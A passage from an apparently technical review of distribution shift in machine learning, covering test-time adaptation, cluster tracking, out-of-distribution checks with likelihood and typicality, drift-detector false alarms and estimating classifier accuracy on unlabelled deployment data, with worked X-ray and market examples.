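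STAD is the most consistent of these methods, but when the classes are shuffled it makes a real difference only on Yearbook. Its largest gain, 17 points on FMoW-Time, appears only when the images are sorted by class. The land use changed in the same way in both versions of the test, so the gain must come from the long runs of one class. LAME, which uses only the current batch, gains 14 points from the same runs. When STAD received the sorted images one at a time, its gain fell to about 2 points.

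Removing the memory link between successive centres lowered STAD's accuracy to 61.0% on Yearbook, far below that of the unadapted classifier, and to 68.9% on the sorted FMoW-Time images.

Real data may well arrive in runs, though rarely in perfect order, as when a clinic sees one kind of patient on Mondays. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) models the order with a matrix of probabilities that one class follows another. The method includes an optional check, which makes it return to the original classifier when the order provides no consistent evidence.

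Moving the centres works poorly on blurred or noisy images. On CIFAR-10-C, which adds such corruptions to small photographs, STAD raised average accuracy from 73.5% to 77.0%, while methods that adapt the earlier layers reached 85% to 88%. On a re-collected version of ImageNet with shuffled classes, STAD's accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

Schirmer and colleagues tried several settings for most methods and reported the best result, which someone without deployment labels cannot do. On shuffled Yearbook images, STAD's accuracy changed by less than 0.01 points as either of its κ settings went from 50 to 5,000, but they report this check only for Yearbook.

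### When clusters swap names

Once the labelled source data are gone, a cluster can be linked to its class only through its continuity with earlier clusters. *Comparative Analysis of Extreme Verification Latency Learning Algorithms* (Umer and Polikar, 2020) reviews trackers for streams that have labels only at the start. One tracker, SCARGC, divides each batch into clusters and gives each cluster the class of the nearest earlier cluster centre.

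SCARGC can mislabel clusters if the data move too far between batches. In the X-ray example, the scores of healthy patients are centred on 0 and those of ill patients on 2.12. Suppose a new scanner adds 1.2 to every score, and the tracker finds the new centres exactly. The healthy centre is now at 1.2, which is closer to the old ill centre than to the old healthy one, so SCARGC labels both clusters ill. If the scores had risen in two steps of 0.6, with a batch after each, both clusters would have kept their correct labels. Smaller, more frequent batches therefore help, though they make the estimate of each centre noisier.

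Frequent batches are not enough to track two classes that cross. Suppose a classifier tells phones from cameras by size. On some scale, the centre of the phone class starts at 0 and rises by 0.3 a year, while the centre of the camera class starts at 2 and falls by 0.3 a year. After three years phones are centred at 0.9 and cameras at 1.1, and a year later phones are at 1.2 and cameras at 0.8.

A random-walk tracker gives shorter moves higher probability, so it estimates that both classes turned back by 0.1, and from then on it labels phones as cameras. A tracker that extrapolates trends gets the right answer here, but it would be wrong if the classes had turned back. The centres alone are not enough to tell which happened. Once the clusters have separated again, a classifier that was right 95% of the time may be right only 5% of the time, with the same confidence and an equally good fit.

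One warning sign is that the centres move close together. On CIFAR-10-C, the spread of STAD's centres shrank along with its accuracy, and the researchers suggest using this spread as an alarm. Another sign is a sudden reversal of the estimated class proportions. If 90% of the items are phones and the model swaps the two classes, the estimated share of phones drops to 10%.

An alarm based on the classifier's confidence may miss the swap, because the predictions after it are wrong but confident. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) calculates a lower bound on an adapted model's error from the share of its predictions that are uncertain, so the bound stays low after the swap. Under the paper's assumptions, the method limits the rate of false alarms, but it does not guarantee that every failure sets off an alarm.

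A few labels are much more reliable. If 95% of a cluster belongs to one class, the majority label among five randomly checked items will be wrong only about 0.1% of the time.

### Tracking a classifier's own parameters

The latent state can also be the parameters of an ordinary classifier. *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (Corrales and Ríos Insua, 2026) describes this general case. For each batch, its procedure widens the uncertainty about the parameters to allow for drift, updates the parameters using the unlabelled inputs, and averages the predictions over the plausible parameter values.

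The update is the difficult step because it needs a probability for the inputs. STAD's mixture provides one, but an ordinary classifier gives only the probability of a label for each input. Corrales and Ríos Insua replace the missing probability with exp(−βℓ), where ℓ is a loss that needs no labels and β controls how strongly the batch affects the update. A common choice for ℓ is the entropy of the predictions, which is low when the predictions are confident.

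Relying on confidence is risky, because a classifier that calls every patient healthy with complete certainty has the lowest possible entropy. In a milder failure, which *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) calls error accumulation, early mistakes distort the updates, and the distorted model makes more mistakes.

The drift variance is also harder to set here. In the exposure example, each batch measured the state directly, so the differences between batches showed how fast it moved, whereas the entropy is only a score for the parameters. Corrales and Ríos Insua say that the scale of the drift is not directly identifiable from unlabelled data and leave the analyst to choose it.

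Pulling the parameters back towards their source values before each update prevents unlimited drift but underestimates permanent changes. If the pull is 10% and the source value is 0, an estimate of 0.50 becomes 0.45 before the next batch arrives. With the same pull and a gain of 0.1, the estimate would settle at 0.32 even if every batch on its own gave an estimate of 0.6.

Another option is to multiply the previous variance by 1/δ, with δ between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to adding (1 − δ)/δ times the previous variance. The paper prints the numerator as δ − 1, which would make the added variance negative.

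The evidence for the framework is still limited. On CIFAR-10-C, one version reached an average accuracy of 82%, against 80% for the best competitors and 56% without adaptation. But that version keeps a single best value for the parameters and discards the uncertainty from earlier batches, so the test provides little evidence about whether tracking uncertainty helps. The researchers also adapted the network to each corruption separately, so the test did not involve a gradual shift.

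### States that jump

Some changes are sudden, such as the start of an epidemic or a stock-market crisis. A latent regime model represents them with a state that jumps between a few distinct values with fixed probabilities.

Suppose that each day a calm market has a 1% chance of entering a crisis and a crisis has a 4% chance of ending. The market is calm today, and the price swings on each of the next three days are 20 times as likely in a crisis as in a calm period. Bayes' rule puts the probability of a crisis at 17% after the first day, 80% after the second and 99% after the third, so the model detects the jump quickly, but only after it has happened.

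Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, studies what such jumps do to a classifier's error. If only the mix of regimes changes, then

change in error = (new crisis share − training crisis share) × (error in crises − error in calm periods).

If crises rose from 5% to 40% of the data, a classifier with an error rate of 10% in calm periods and 30% in crises would have an overall error rate 7 percentage points higher.

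Poudel fitted a two-regime model to 25 years of daily prices for ten stock indices. He trained classifiers on eight years of data to predict the direction of the next day's price, then tested them on the following two years. For each of the 84 test periods, he multiplied the change in crisis share by a measure of how different the two regimes look. When he used the actual crisis share in the test period, this product had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the change in error. When he used only training data, the correlation was 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.27.

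The correlation of 0.73 is less impressive than it looks because Poudel calculated the change in error from quantities already in the formula. The formula's result and the change in error both include the same change in crisis share, so some correlation was inevitable.

The figure of 0.08 also needs care because he used the daily probability of entering a crisis as a forecast of the crisis share over two years. These quantities can be very different. In the example above, the daily probability is 1%, but in the long run the market is in crisis 20% of the time. Using the long-run share would not help much, because it is usually close to the share in the training data and so predicts almost no shift.

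Crises are also rare. With these probabilities, eight years of trading would contain only about 16, too few to estimate precisely how often they begin.

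## Checking whether the fitted model covers the new data

A fitted model returns an answer even when it cannot represent the true change. EM will estimate a prevalence for a batch from a faulty scanner, and a VAE trained on X-rays will encode a photograph of a cow. Before using the answer, the analyst should check whether the model could have produced the new data.

### Why a high likelihood is no reassurance

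A natural first check is the likelihood, the probability density that the model gives to the new data. In 2019 this check turned out to fail badly on images. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) discusses the best-known case. Glow, a network that computes exact densities, was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of subjects such as frogs, ships and trucks. It gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, a collection of house-number images, than to its own training images, even though the pictures it generated never looked like house numbers.

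A standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions shows how a point can have high density and still be unlike typical samples. The log-density is a constant minus half the squared length of x, so it is highest at the origin. The squared length of a sample is the sum of 1,000 independent squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean 1,000 and standard deviation about 45. The density at the origin is about e^500 times the density at a typical sample, but the region around the origin is so small that in practice no sample falls there. Nearly all samples lie in a thin shell about 32 units from the origin.

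Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain why a whole data set can score too high. The average log-likelihood of deployment data under a model p is

−KL(q ‖ p) − H(q),

where the first term measures the mismatch with the model and H(q) is the entropy, which measures how varied the new data are. Suppose the 1,000-dimensional normal is a perfect model of the source, and the new data have half the standard deviation in every dimension. The mismatch lowers the average by 318, but the smaller entropy raises it by 693, so the new data score 375 higher than the source data. House numbers are plainer than photographs of animals and vehicles, which fits this account. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the entropies, however, and they accept that a poor fit may be part of the cause.

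### The typicality test

Nalisnick and colleagues proposed checking whether the likelihood is close to its usual value, instead of whether it is high. Their test has three steps:

1. Average −log p(x) over the training data and over the batch, and take the absolute difference.
2. Draw many batches of the same size from held-out source data and calculate the same difference for each.
3. Flag the new batch if its difference exceeds 99% of theirs.

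With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and every batch of ten, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. It flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100, whose photographs are similar to CIFAR-10's. When the model was trained on celebrity faces, the CIFAR images had almost the same likelihoods as the faces, so the test could not separate them.

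A large change in the data can leave a single average the same. If the mean of every coordinate in the 1,000-dimensional example rises by 0.6 and the standard deviation falls to 0.8, the average squared length is still 1,000 × (0.36 + 0.64) = 1,000, so the average log-likelihood doesn't change. Yet the mean of any one coordinate in a batch of 100 would be about six standard errors from its old value.

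### Likelihood tests in 2025 and 2026

Newer image models still have this problem. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained a flow-matching model on CIFAR-10. Such a model gradually turns random noise into images, and it can also run in reverse. If an image comes from the source distribution and the model is accurate, running the model in reverse turns the image into 3,072 independent values from a standard normal distribution. The researchers can therefore test a single image by checking whether its values follow that distribution and whether they are free of repeating patterns.

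The shifted values in the last example would fail the first test. Normal values sorted from smallest to largest would pass the first and fail the second. The table gives the AUROC for telling single CIFAR-10 images from two other collections:

| Score | SVHN | CelebA faces |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.105 | 0.496 |
| Typicality | 0.790 | 0.421 |
| Bell-curve and pattern tests | 0.946 | 0.671 |

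The new tests are clearly better, but a score of 0.671 is still weak for telling faces from animals and vehicles. The tests also flag some ordinary CIFAR-10 images with large plain backgrounds, because the model does not turn those areas into proper noise.

Bomatter and colleagues shrank the larger images instead of enlarging the smaller ones, because enlargement leaves blur that a detector can pick up. An earlier detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CelebA had dropped from 0.999 to 0.502 once the blur was removed. Some high published scores may therefore mostly reflect how the images were processed.

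*SCOPED* (2025) extends typicality to diffusion models, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that typicality has much the same faults as density. In the normal distribution example, there is no obvious reason to judge a point by its distance from the centre rather than by some other feature.

Counterintuitive likelihood behavior may be less common in tabular data than in images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) treats it as rare in tables, as its title indicates. Likelihood can still be a poor test there. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fitted models to one class at a time in five tabular data sets and tested them on the other classes. A test based on likelihood alone missed 23% of batches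 of 1,000 rows, while a test that used more of the model's structure missed none.

### Four checks

An analyst can do better than look at one number. These checks are in the order in which to run them:

| Check | What a failure shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fit the model to half of the batch, simulate data from it, and compare them with the other half | The model does not reproduce the batch, either because of the shift or because it never fitted well | A rival model may fit equally well, or the comparison may omit what changed |
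| 2. Create known shifts in held-out source data and try to recover them | The method gets even a known shift wrong | The real shift may be of another kind |
| 3. Refit with other random seeds, numbers of groups and encoders | The description depends on an arbitrary choice | All the fits may share a false assumption |
| 4. Run the method on unshifted batches of the size in use | Some alarms at that size are noise or misfit | A method that never raises an alarm also passes |

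### Comparing the model with the other half of the batch

The first check fits the model to one half of the data and tests it on the other, because a model matches the data it was fitted to too closely for that data to be a fair test. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) and *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) both use separate data for this reason. According to the 2022 paper, a good check rejects a model that misses something the analyst cares about and accepts a correct one.

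When the scanner adds half a unit to every X-ray score, a label-shift analysis estimates a prevalence of about 27% instead of 10%. About 34% of patients simulated from the fitted mixture score below −0.1, compared with only 25% of the real patients. With 250 patients in the second half, the gap must exceed 8.7 points to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the check would often miss this fault. With 1,000 patients, it would nearly always detect it. But the check could not detect a scanner that makes some healthy people look exactly like ill ones, however many patients there were, because label shift fits those scores perfectly.

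A rejection is also ambiguous, since no model of real data is exactly right. Bhumika K and colleagues measured how much this matters. Their models are probabilistic circuits, which combine simple distributions through many layers of mixtures and products. Their own test compares the batch's average likelihoods at many points inside the circuit with the values the model predicts. They aimed for 5% false alarms and tried the tests first on data simulated from the model, then on real data from the source class:

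| Test | Simulated batches of 1,000 | Real unshifted batches of 100 | Real unshifted batches of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many likelihoods inside the circuit | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Overall likelihood | 5% | 7% | 45% |
| Typicality | 5% | 9% | 75% |
| MMD | 5% | 17% | 81% |

All four tests work as intended when the model is exactly right. On real data, a larger batch makes a small misfit easier to detect, which causes false alarms when no shift has happened. Images are even harder to model. On full-resolution handwritten digits, the researchers' own test raised false alarms in 82% of batches of 1,000. The analyst should therefore run the same split check on unshifted source batches and see whether the new batch fits noticeably worse than they do.

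The circuit test helps locate the misfit. When a model of handwritten zeros was tested on a batch of eights, the largest discrepancies were in the middle of the image, where an eight has an extra stroke. The researchers treat such results as clues to the misfit's location, not its cause.

The test compares only selected averages, so it cannot distinguish two distributions that agree on all of them. Comparing encoded features instead of pixels has the same problem, but it is often necessary because a VAE's simulated images are noticeably blurrier than real ones. An encoder trained to recognize pneumonia may discard the grain of the image. If it does, and a new scanner changes only the grain, the simulated and real features will still match. Repeating the comparison with an encoder trained for another purpose, and with simple measurements such as brightness and contrast, reduces the chance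 of missing such a change.

### Creating known shifts

For the second check, the analyst changes held-out source data in a known way and runs the whole method as if the labels were missing. Changes such as discarding healthy patients and brightening images are worth testing together in the same batch as well as separately, because a method that recovers each change on its own may still attribute part of one to the other.

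Repeating this check on many batches also tests the stated uncertainty. Over 100 batches with a known prevalence of 30%, the 95% interval should contain 30% about 95 times. If it does so only 80 times, the intervals are too narrow even under ideal conditions. Varying the size of the shift shows the smallest one the method can detect.

Some of the created shifts should break the method's assumption. For example, the analyst can add half a unit to every score to see in advance whether the first check catches this fault at her batch size. If it does not, she needs the scanner's maintenance records before she can trust an estimate like this one.

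### Refitting the model

The third check is whether the description stays the same under choices that should not matter. In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) give an example where it changed. They trained Glow on pictures of trousers and sneakers and then scored handwritten digits. With the usual prior, a single bell curve, the digits had an average negative log-likelihood of 1,372. With a prior made of two separate bell curves, one for each kind of clothing, it was 2,680, so the digits became far less probable. A VAE showed the same pattern.

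The experiment concerns likelihoods and only two classes of clothing, so it is indirect evidence about descriptions of a shift. But it shows that a choice many analysts leave at its default can affect whether unfamiliar data look familiar.

To compare two fits, the analyst first has to match their hidden groups by members, because the order of the groups is arbitrary. A fit with four groups may split one of the groups from a fit with two. If both parts have grown, the description "this kind of patient has become more common" still holds. Continuous factors can also be rotated from one fit to another, so the total movement may match even though the named factors do not. The report should leave out any finding that changes between fits.

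EM for label shift normally reaches the same prevalence from every starting point, whether or not label shift holds, so agreement between these runs does not support the label shift assumption. It is more useful to refit the model under a different assumption, such as one that allows the images within each class to change. If that model fits the batch as well but gives a different prevalence, we cannot tell from the data which estimate is right.

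### False alarms and batch size

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every day, raises one or two false alarms a month. Many monitoring tools raise more. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) ran several detectors over 30 days without any shift. The population stability index (PSI), a common industry measure, raised alarms on nearly all 30 days when batches had fewer than about 200 examples, but was much steadier with larger batches. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and a test based on density differences were more reliable with small batches, though their false-alarm rates still varied.

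The population stability index (PSI) sorts a feature's values into bins and adds up (q_b − p_b) ln(q_b/p_b), where p_b and q_b are the shares of the source data and of the batch in bin b. With ten equally filled bins, a large source sample and no shift, its average is about 9/n for a batch of n examples. For 100 examples the average is 0.09, just below the 0.1 that many users take as a warning, and a given feature will exceed 0.1 about a third of the time. For 1,000 examples the average is only 0.009. A fixed threshold therefore produces more false alarms on smaller batches.

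The analyst can measure her method's false alarm rate by running it on unshifted batches of the size she will use. With 200 batches, she can estimate a 5% rate to within about three percentage points. Whole weeks from the source period make better batches than random draws, because real patients arrive in clusters and ordinary weeks differ from one another more than random samples do. If the rate is too high, she can raise the threshold until the rate is acceptable, then retest the method on the shifts she created to see which ones it still detects.

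*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* compares three open-source tools for detecting shift in aerial pictures, using the features just before each classifier's last layer. In the main example, the classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% on its own collection to 84.4% on a new one. Two of the tools, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, test windows of 16, 32 or 64 images. Larger windows generally improved detection, but the choice of test also mattered. Alibi-Detect's Cramér–von Mises test had a high detection rate even with 16 images, while NannyML's Hellinger distance had a low rate at that size and needed larger windows. The results also varied with the classifier and the new collection, so these rankings may not hold elsewhere.

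The third tool, PyTorch-OOD, scores one image at a time. Its methods had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77. At thresholds that flagged 95% of the new images, they also flagged 83% to 88% of the familiar ones.

Averaging such weak scores over several images gives a strong test. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.77 means that the average scores for old and new data are about one standard deviation apart. Averaging over windows of 16 images widens the gap to about four standard deviations and raises the AUROC to 0.999, provided that every image in the window comes from the new place. If only a quarter of them do, the AUROC falls back to about 0.77.

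Larger windows take longer to fill, which matters for a drone in flight. The study measures only computation time, not this wait, and found that two libraries' versions of the same Kolmogorov–Smirnov test ran at different speeds. It also calculates the detection rate only from shifted windows, so a detector that always raised an alarm would score 100%. Anyone using these results to choose a tool still has to measure its false alarms.

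### A latent test for a changed outcome rate

An alarm may correctly detect a change that is harmless. *Learning to Test* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) states when a change in latent features does indicate a change in how often some outcome occurs. The outcomes are physical failures, such as a pendulum swinging too far or a power grid becoming unstable. The source data include both the conditions and the outcome of each case, but the new data include only the conditions. The aim is to determine whether more than a tolerated share α of the new cases will fail.

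An encoder turns the conditions into latent features. The main assumption is that these features have the same distribution in deployment as in the source among the safe cases, R₀, and among the failing cases, R₁. This is label shift applied to the features instead of the inputs. If the failure rate in the batch is π, the features follow the mixture

Q = (1 − π)R₀ + πR₁.

The test compares Q with a reference mixture whose failure rate is α/2. For MMD and similar distances D, the distance between them is

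|π − α/2| × D(R₀, R₁).

With a tolerance of 10%, every acceptable failure rate lies within 0.05 × D(R₀, R₁) of the reference, and every higher rate lies further away. If R₀ and R₁ differ, a fall in the failure rate from 5% to 1% therefore changes the features but doesn't raise an alarm. To allow for sampling error, the researchers set the threshold by simulating batches with acceptable failure rates from labelled source cases.

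They tried the test on a simulated spring, a simulated pendulum and a benchmark of simulated power-grid faults, aiming for 10% false alarms:

| Method | False alarms (spring, pendulum, grid) | Missed failures (spring, pendulum, grid) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test on the raw conditions | 100%, 100%, 1% | 47%, 0%, 18% |
| Classifier's predicted failure rate | 17%, 83%, 100% | 0%, 56%, 0% |
| Latent test, encoder trained only to reconstruct | 100%, 0%, 11% | 54%, 100%, 0% |
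| Full latent test | 14%, 13%, 10% | 0%, 2%, 1% |

Only the full test works on all three systems. The third row shows that an analyst who creates only changes in proportions for the second check can approve an encoder that fails when the conditions change. The simpler encoder did as well as the full method on the grid, where the researchers changed only the share of failing cases. When they changed the conditions themselves, it raised an alarm on every safe batch from the spring and missed every dangerous batch from the pendulum.

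Training the encoder does not make the assumption true. If R₀ and R₁ drift by at most a known amount, raising the threshold by that amount controls the false alarm rate in large samples, but makes small rises in the failure rate harder to detect. The problem is bigger when more than a share α of the new conditions have no counterpart in the source. Zheng and colleagues construct two systems that agree on all the source data and set off any test equally often, even though none of the unfamiliar cases fails in one system and all of them fail in the other.

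The encoder may also discard features that were unrelated to failure in the source data. This makes the assumption easier to satisfy, because those features can then change without violating it. But if one of them begins to cause failures after deployment, the test cannot detect this.

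## From the description of a shift to an accuracy estimate

A good description of a shift still leaves open how often the classifier is now wrong. In the X-ray example, the classifier gave the right answer for 89% of source patients: out of every 1,000, it flagged 80 ill ones and left 810 healthy ones unflagged. The flag rate then rose from 17% to 31%, and the three explanations of that rise imply different accuracies:

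| Per 1,000 patients | Ill and flagged | Healthy and not flagged | Accuracy | Ill patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | 80 | 810 | 89% | 20 |
| Label shift | 240 | 630 | 87% | 60 |
| Covariate shift | 146 | 673 | 82% | 17 |
| Faulty scanner | 80 | 670 | 75% | 20 |

The flag rate changes by 14 percentage points in all three cases, but accuracy falls by 2, 7 or 14 points. The harm also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Label shift lowers accuracy the least but triples the number of ill patients missed. If missing an ill patient is more than four times as bad as flagging a healthy one, label shift does more harm than the faulty scanner.

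### Reweighting the labelled source cases

A fitted shift model gives an accuracy estimate through its importance weights. The analyst takes the n labelled source cases, gives each the weight w(x, y) = q(x, y)/p(x, y), and calculates

estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ_i w(x_i, y_i) × correct_i,

where correct_i is 1 if the classifier got case i right and 0 otherwise. Under label shift, the weights are 3 for ill patients and 0.78 for healthy ones, so the 80 and 810 correct answers count as 240 and 630, which gives 87%. Under covariate shift, the weights are 0.31/0.17 = 1.82 for flagged patients and 0.69/0.83 = 0.83 for unflagged ones, which gives 82%. The faulty scanner also has correct weights, including 2.56 for healthy patients with a flag, but the unlabelled flags cannot reveal them.

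Errors in the estimated prevalence have little effect here because sensitivity and specificity differ by only 10 points. A prevalence estimate that is 6 points too high changes the estimated accuracy by 0.6 points, while choosing the wrong explanation for the shift can change it by 12 points.

Weighting also makes the estimate noisier, because a few cases count for more. With 1,000 source patients, the standard error is 1.0 point without weights and 1.4 points with the label-shift weights. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* that weighting is worthwhile only when the squared bias it removes exceeds the variance it adds. In the X-ray case, the bias is 2 points, and the two quantities are equal at about 250 source patients. With fewer patients, reporting the old 89% would have a smaller expected squared error than reweighting,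 even if the analyst knew the weights exactly.

When labels and a few features shift together, the weights have to depend on both. Suppose a classifier detects 60% of COVID-19 infections in older people and 90% in younger people, and correctly classifies 90% of uninfected people in both groups. With equal numbers of older and younger people and 40% of each group infected, its accuracy is 84%. The variant described earlier raises the infected share to 80% among older people and 50% among younger people, and accuracy falls to 78%. A label-shift correction would estimate 80%, because it assumes the extra infections are spread evenly across the two age groups.

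SEES, the algorithm that fits such weights, estimates the change in accuracy as the weighted source accuracy minus the unweighted one. On real shifts, *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* reports errors up to 66% lower than those of standard approaches. The typical error of two or three points is a more useful figure than this best case, and it is as large as the entire accuracy loss under label shift in the X-ray example.

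### Reweighting in a latent space

Lu's group applied the same idea to road tests of self-driving cars. Two versions of the driving software rarely encounter the same traffic, so the version with the smoother ride may just have had easier traffic. The researchers measured the rate of uncomfortable driving events, which are scenes where a discomfort score calculated from the movements of the car and the surrounding traffic exceeded a set limit. The same calculation applies to this rate as to a classifier's accuracy.

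Their method has four steps:

1. An encoder turns each scene into 64 latent numbers.
2. A classifier tries to tell from these numbers which of two periods a scene comes from. If it cannot, there is nothing to correct. If it succeeds too easily (above about 60% accuracy), the periods differ too widely for a local correction, and the method stops.
3. Otherwise, the method looks for regions of the latent space where one period has clearly more scenes than the other.
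4. Each scene in such a region gets the ratio of the two periods' shares as its weight, up to a cap. All other scenes keep a weight of 1.

The method assumes that scenes with the same latent numbers have the same average event rate in both periods, which is covariate shift in the latent space.

The main test used scenes in which another vehicle cuts in. With the software version fixed, the researchers reweighted one week's data to predict the event rates of two other weeks, with relative errors of 0.96% and 0.50%. However, there was little difference between weeks to correct. In the one comparison for which the researchers report the event rates, they were 6.24% and 6.08%, a relative difference of about 2.6%.

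A second test covered all kinds of traffic scenes, with about 90,000 scenes a day. Using the first day's event rate unchanged gave relative errors of 4.21% and 6.49% for the next two days, and reweighting reduced them to 0.63% and 0.97%. But the event rate was only about 1.1%, or roughly 1,000 events a day. If events are independent, two such daily rates typically differ by about 4% by chance. Part of the original difference may therefore have been noise, and the close agreement after reweighting was probably partly luck.

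The study also gives a real example of a detectable shift with little effect. The classifier told different weeks apart 53.4% of the time, so the distributions differed on at least 6.8% of their probability, but the event rate changed by only 0.16 percentage points. The correction depended on the encoder. With 128 latent numbers instead of 64, the method found no regions to reweight, so it made no correction.

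### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Some estimators skip the shift model and use only the classifier's confidence. The best known is average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed in the paper that also proves that no estimator can work for every shift. The rule is simple:

1. Give every labelled source case a confidence score, such as the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class.
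2. Find the threshold below which the share of source cases equals the classifier's source error rate.
3. Estimate the deployment error as the share of the batch below the same threshold.

In this example, the measure of confidence is the distance between a patient's X-ray score and the cut-off of 1.28. The source error rate is 11%, so ATC sets its threshold at 0.29, the distance within which 11% of source patients fall. In a batch of 70% healthy and 30% ill patients, about 12% fall within that distance, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 88%. Under label shift, the true accuracy is 87%, very close to the estimate. If instead the scanner makes two in nine healthy patients look exactly like ill ones, the distribution of scores is the same and ATC still estimates 88%, but the true accuracy is 75%.

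In the original experiments, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. A later comparison is less favourable. Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, tested it against several alternatives, including their own. The table gives the average error in percentage points:

| Deployment data | Average confidence | Reweighting by confidence | ATC | COT | ALSA |
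|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected photographs) | 4.8 | 5.7 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10-C (corrupted photographs) | 6.6 | 7.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C (corrupted photographs) | 9.5 | 9.0 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| Amazon reviews (a different subpopulation) | 3.7 | 2.1 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| MNIST-M (digits on photographic backgrounds) | 13.3 | 16.3 | 13.6 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
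| Office-31 (objects from a different image source) | 38.7 | 32.9 | 41.6 | 11.4 | 7.8 |
| ogbn-arxiv (scientific papers from other years) | 9.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 12.1 | 1.3 |

COT uses optimal transport to compare predicted probabilities, while ALSA works with the classifier's raw scores, before they are converted to probabilities. ALSA learns from labelled source cases which regions of this score space contain mostly correct answers. It uses these regions to estimate the probability that the classifier is right on each case in the batch, then averages those probabilities. If a case falls far from every learned region, ALSA treats the classifier's answer as a guess.

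ATC is most accurate when the new photographs closely resemble the old ones and least accurate when the images come from a different source. An analyst without test labels would not know whether to expect an error of 1 point or 40. ALSA has the smallest worst-case error in the comparison, but its developers ran the tests, and it is less accurate than ATC on ImageNetV2 and the corrupted photographs. On CIFAR-10.2, another newly collected set, the main version of ALSA had an error of 4.2 points, while a variant with a slightly different formula had an error of 0.6. An analyst could not tell from the source labels alone which variant to prefer.

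Estimators of this kind also tend to err in the dangerous direction, by overestimating accuracy. Mishra and Liu (2025) note in *ODD* that this happens often, especially when the shift is large. Neural networks can remain confident on unfamiliar inputs, and the estimators count a confident wrong answer as correct.

Rare classes make this worse, because a classifier trained on few examples of a disease tends to mistake it for a common condition, with too much confidence. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, therefore set a separate ATC threshold for each predicted class. Over 197 shifts in photographs and skin-lesion images, this reduced ATC's average error from 4.4 to 3.5 points. When they tested classifiers only on the two rarest classes, class-specific adjustments reduced the average error of confidence-based estimates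 from 27.0 to 21.7 points, still far too large to be useful.

The MOVAL tool also estimates measures other than accuracy, such as sensitivity, which a hospital worried about missed patients would want to know. But the adjustment only reduced the average error of the sensitivity estimates from 20 points to 15.

### A bound instead of an estimate

Mishra and Liu calculate an upper limit on the error, building on an earlier method called disagreement discrepancy. They train a second network, the critic, to agree with the classifier on the source data and disagree with it on the deployment batch as much as possible. If even a hostile critic can find little to dispute in the new data without contradicting the classifier on the old data, the classifier is probably still accurate. The bound is

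deployment error ≤ source error + (critic's disagreement on the batch − its disagreement on the source) + a sampling allowance.

Suppose the X-ray classifier's source error is 11%, and the critic disagrees with it on 25% of the batch and 2% of the source data. Without the sampling allowance, the upper limit on the classifier's error on the batch is 34%. With 1,000 source patients, 500 deployment patients and 95% confidence, the allowance adds 9.5 points, so the guaranteed accuracy is about 56%.

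The earlier method's limits can be needlessly pessimistic where the two data sets overlap, because it rewards the critic for agreeing on source cases and for disagreeing on similar batch cases. ODD reduces the reward for disagreeing on those batch cases. In experiments, this gave tighter limits that remained reliable.

The guarantee holds only if the critic's disagreement with the classifier rises from the source data to the batch by at least as much as the classifier's error does, and if one labelling rule is correct for both data sets. A scanner that makes healthy people look exactly like ill ones violates the second condition. Every score in the batch then also occurs in the source data, so a critic trained with ODD would probably disagree little with the classifier, and the limit could fall below the true error of 25%.

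### Reproducing the change on labelled data

When operators know which part of a system broke, they can corrupt the labelled data in the same way and measure the effect on the model's performance. Leest and colleagues develop this idea for models that use tables of customer records. Their earlier example showed that importance weighting fails when a data pipeline fills in false zeros. Optimal transport here makes the opposite assumption, that the recording of the data changed but the outcomes did not. It estimated the F1 score to within 0.05 when the pipeline had failed, but was off by 0.41 when customers had really become less active. When both happened together, each method did worse than assuming no change.

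Their method handles the two causes separately. Suppose the customers' ages are missing in 60% of the new records and the pipeline replaces each missing age with 33. The analyst does the same to a random 60% of the labelled records. She then reweights the labelled records to match the new batch on columns the fault did not affect, such as country and activity. Finally, she runs the model on the altered records and compares its predictions with the known labels. The researchers give similar recipes for failed table joins, out-of-date snapshots, delayed events, changed category codes and partial software updates.

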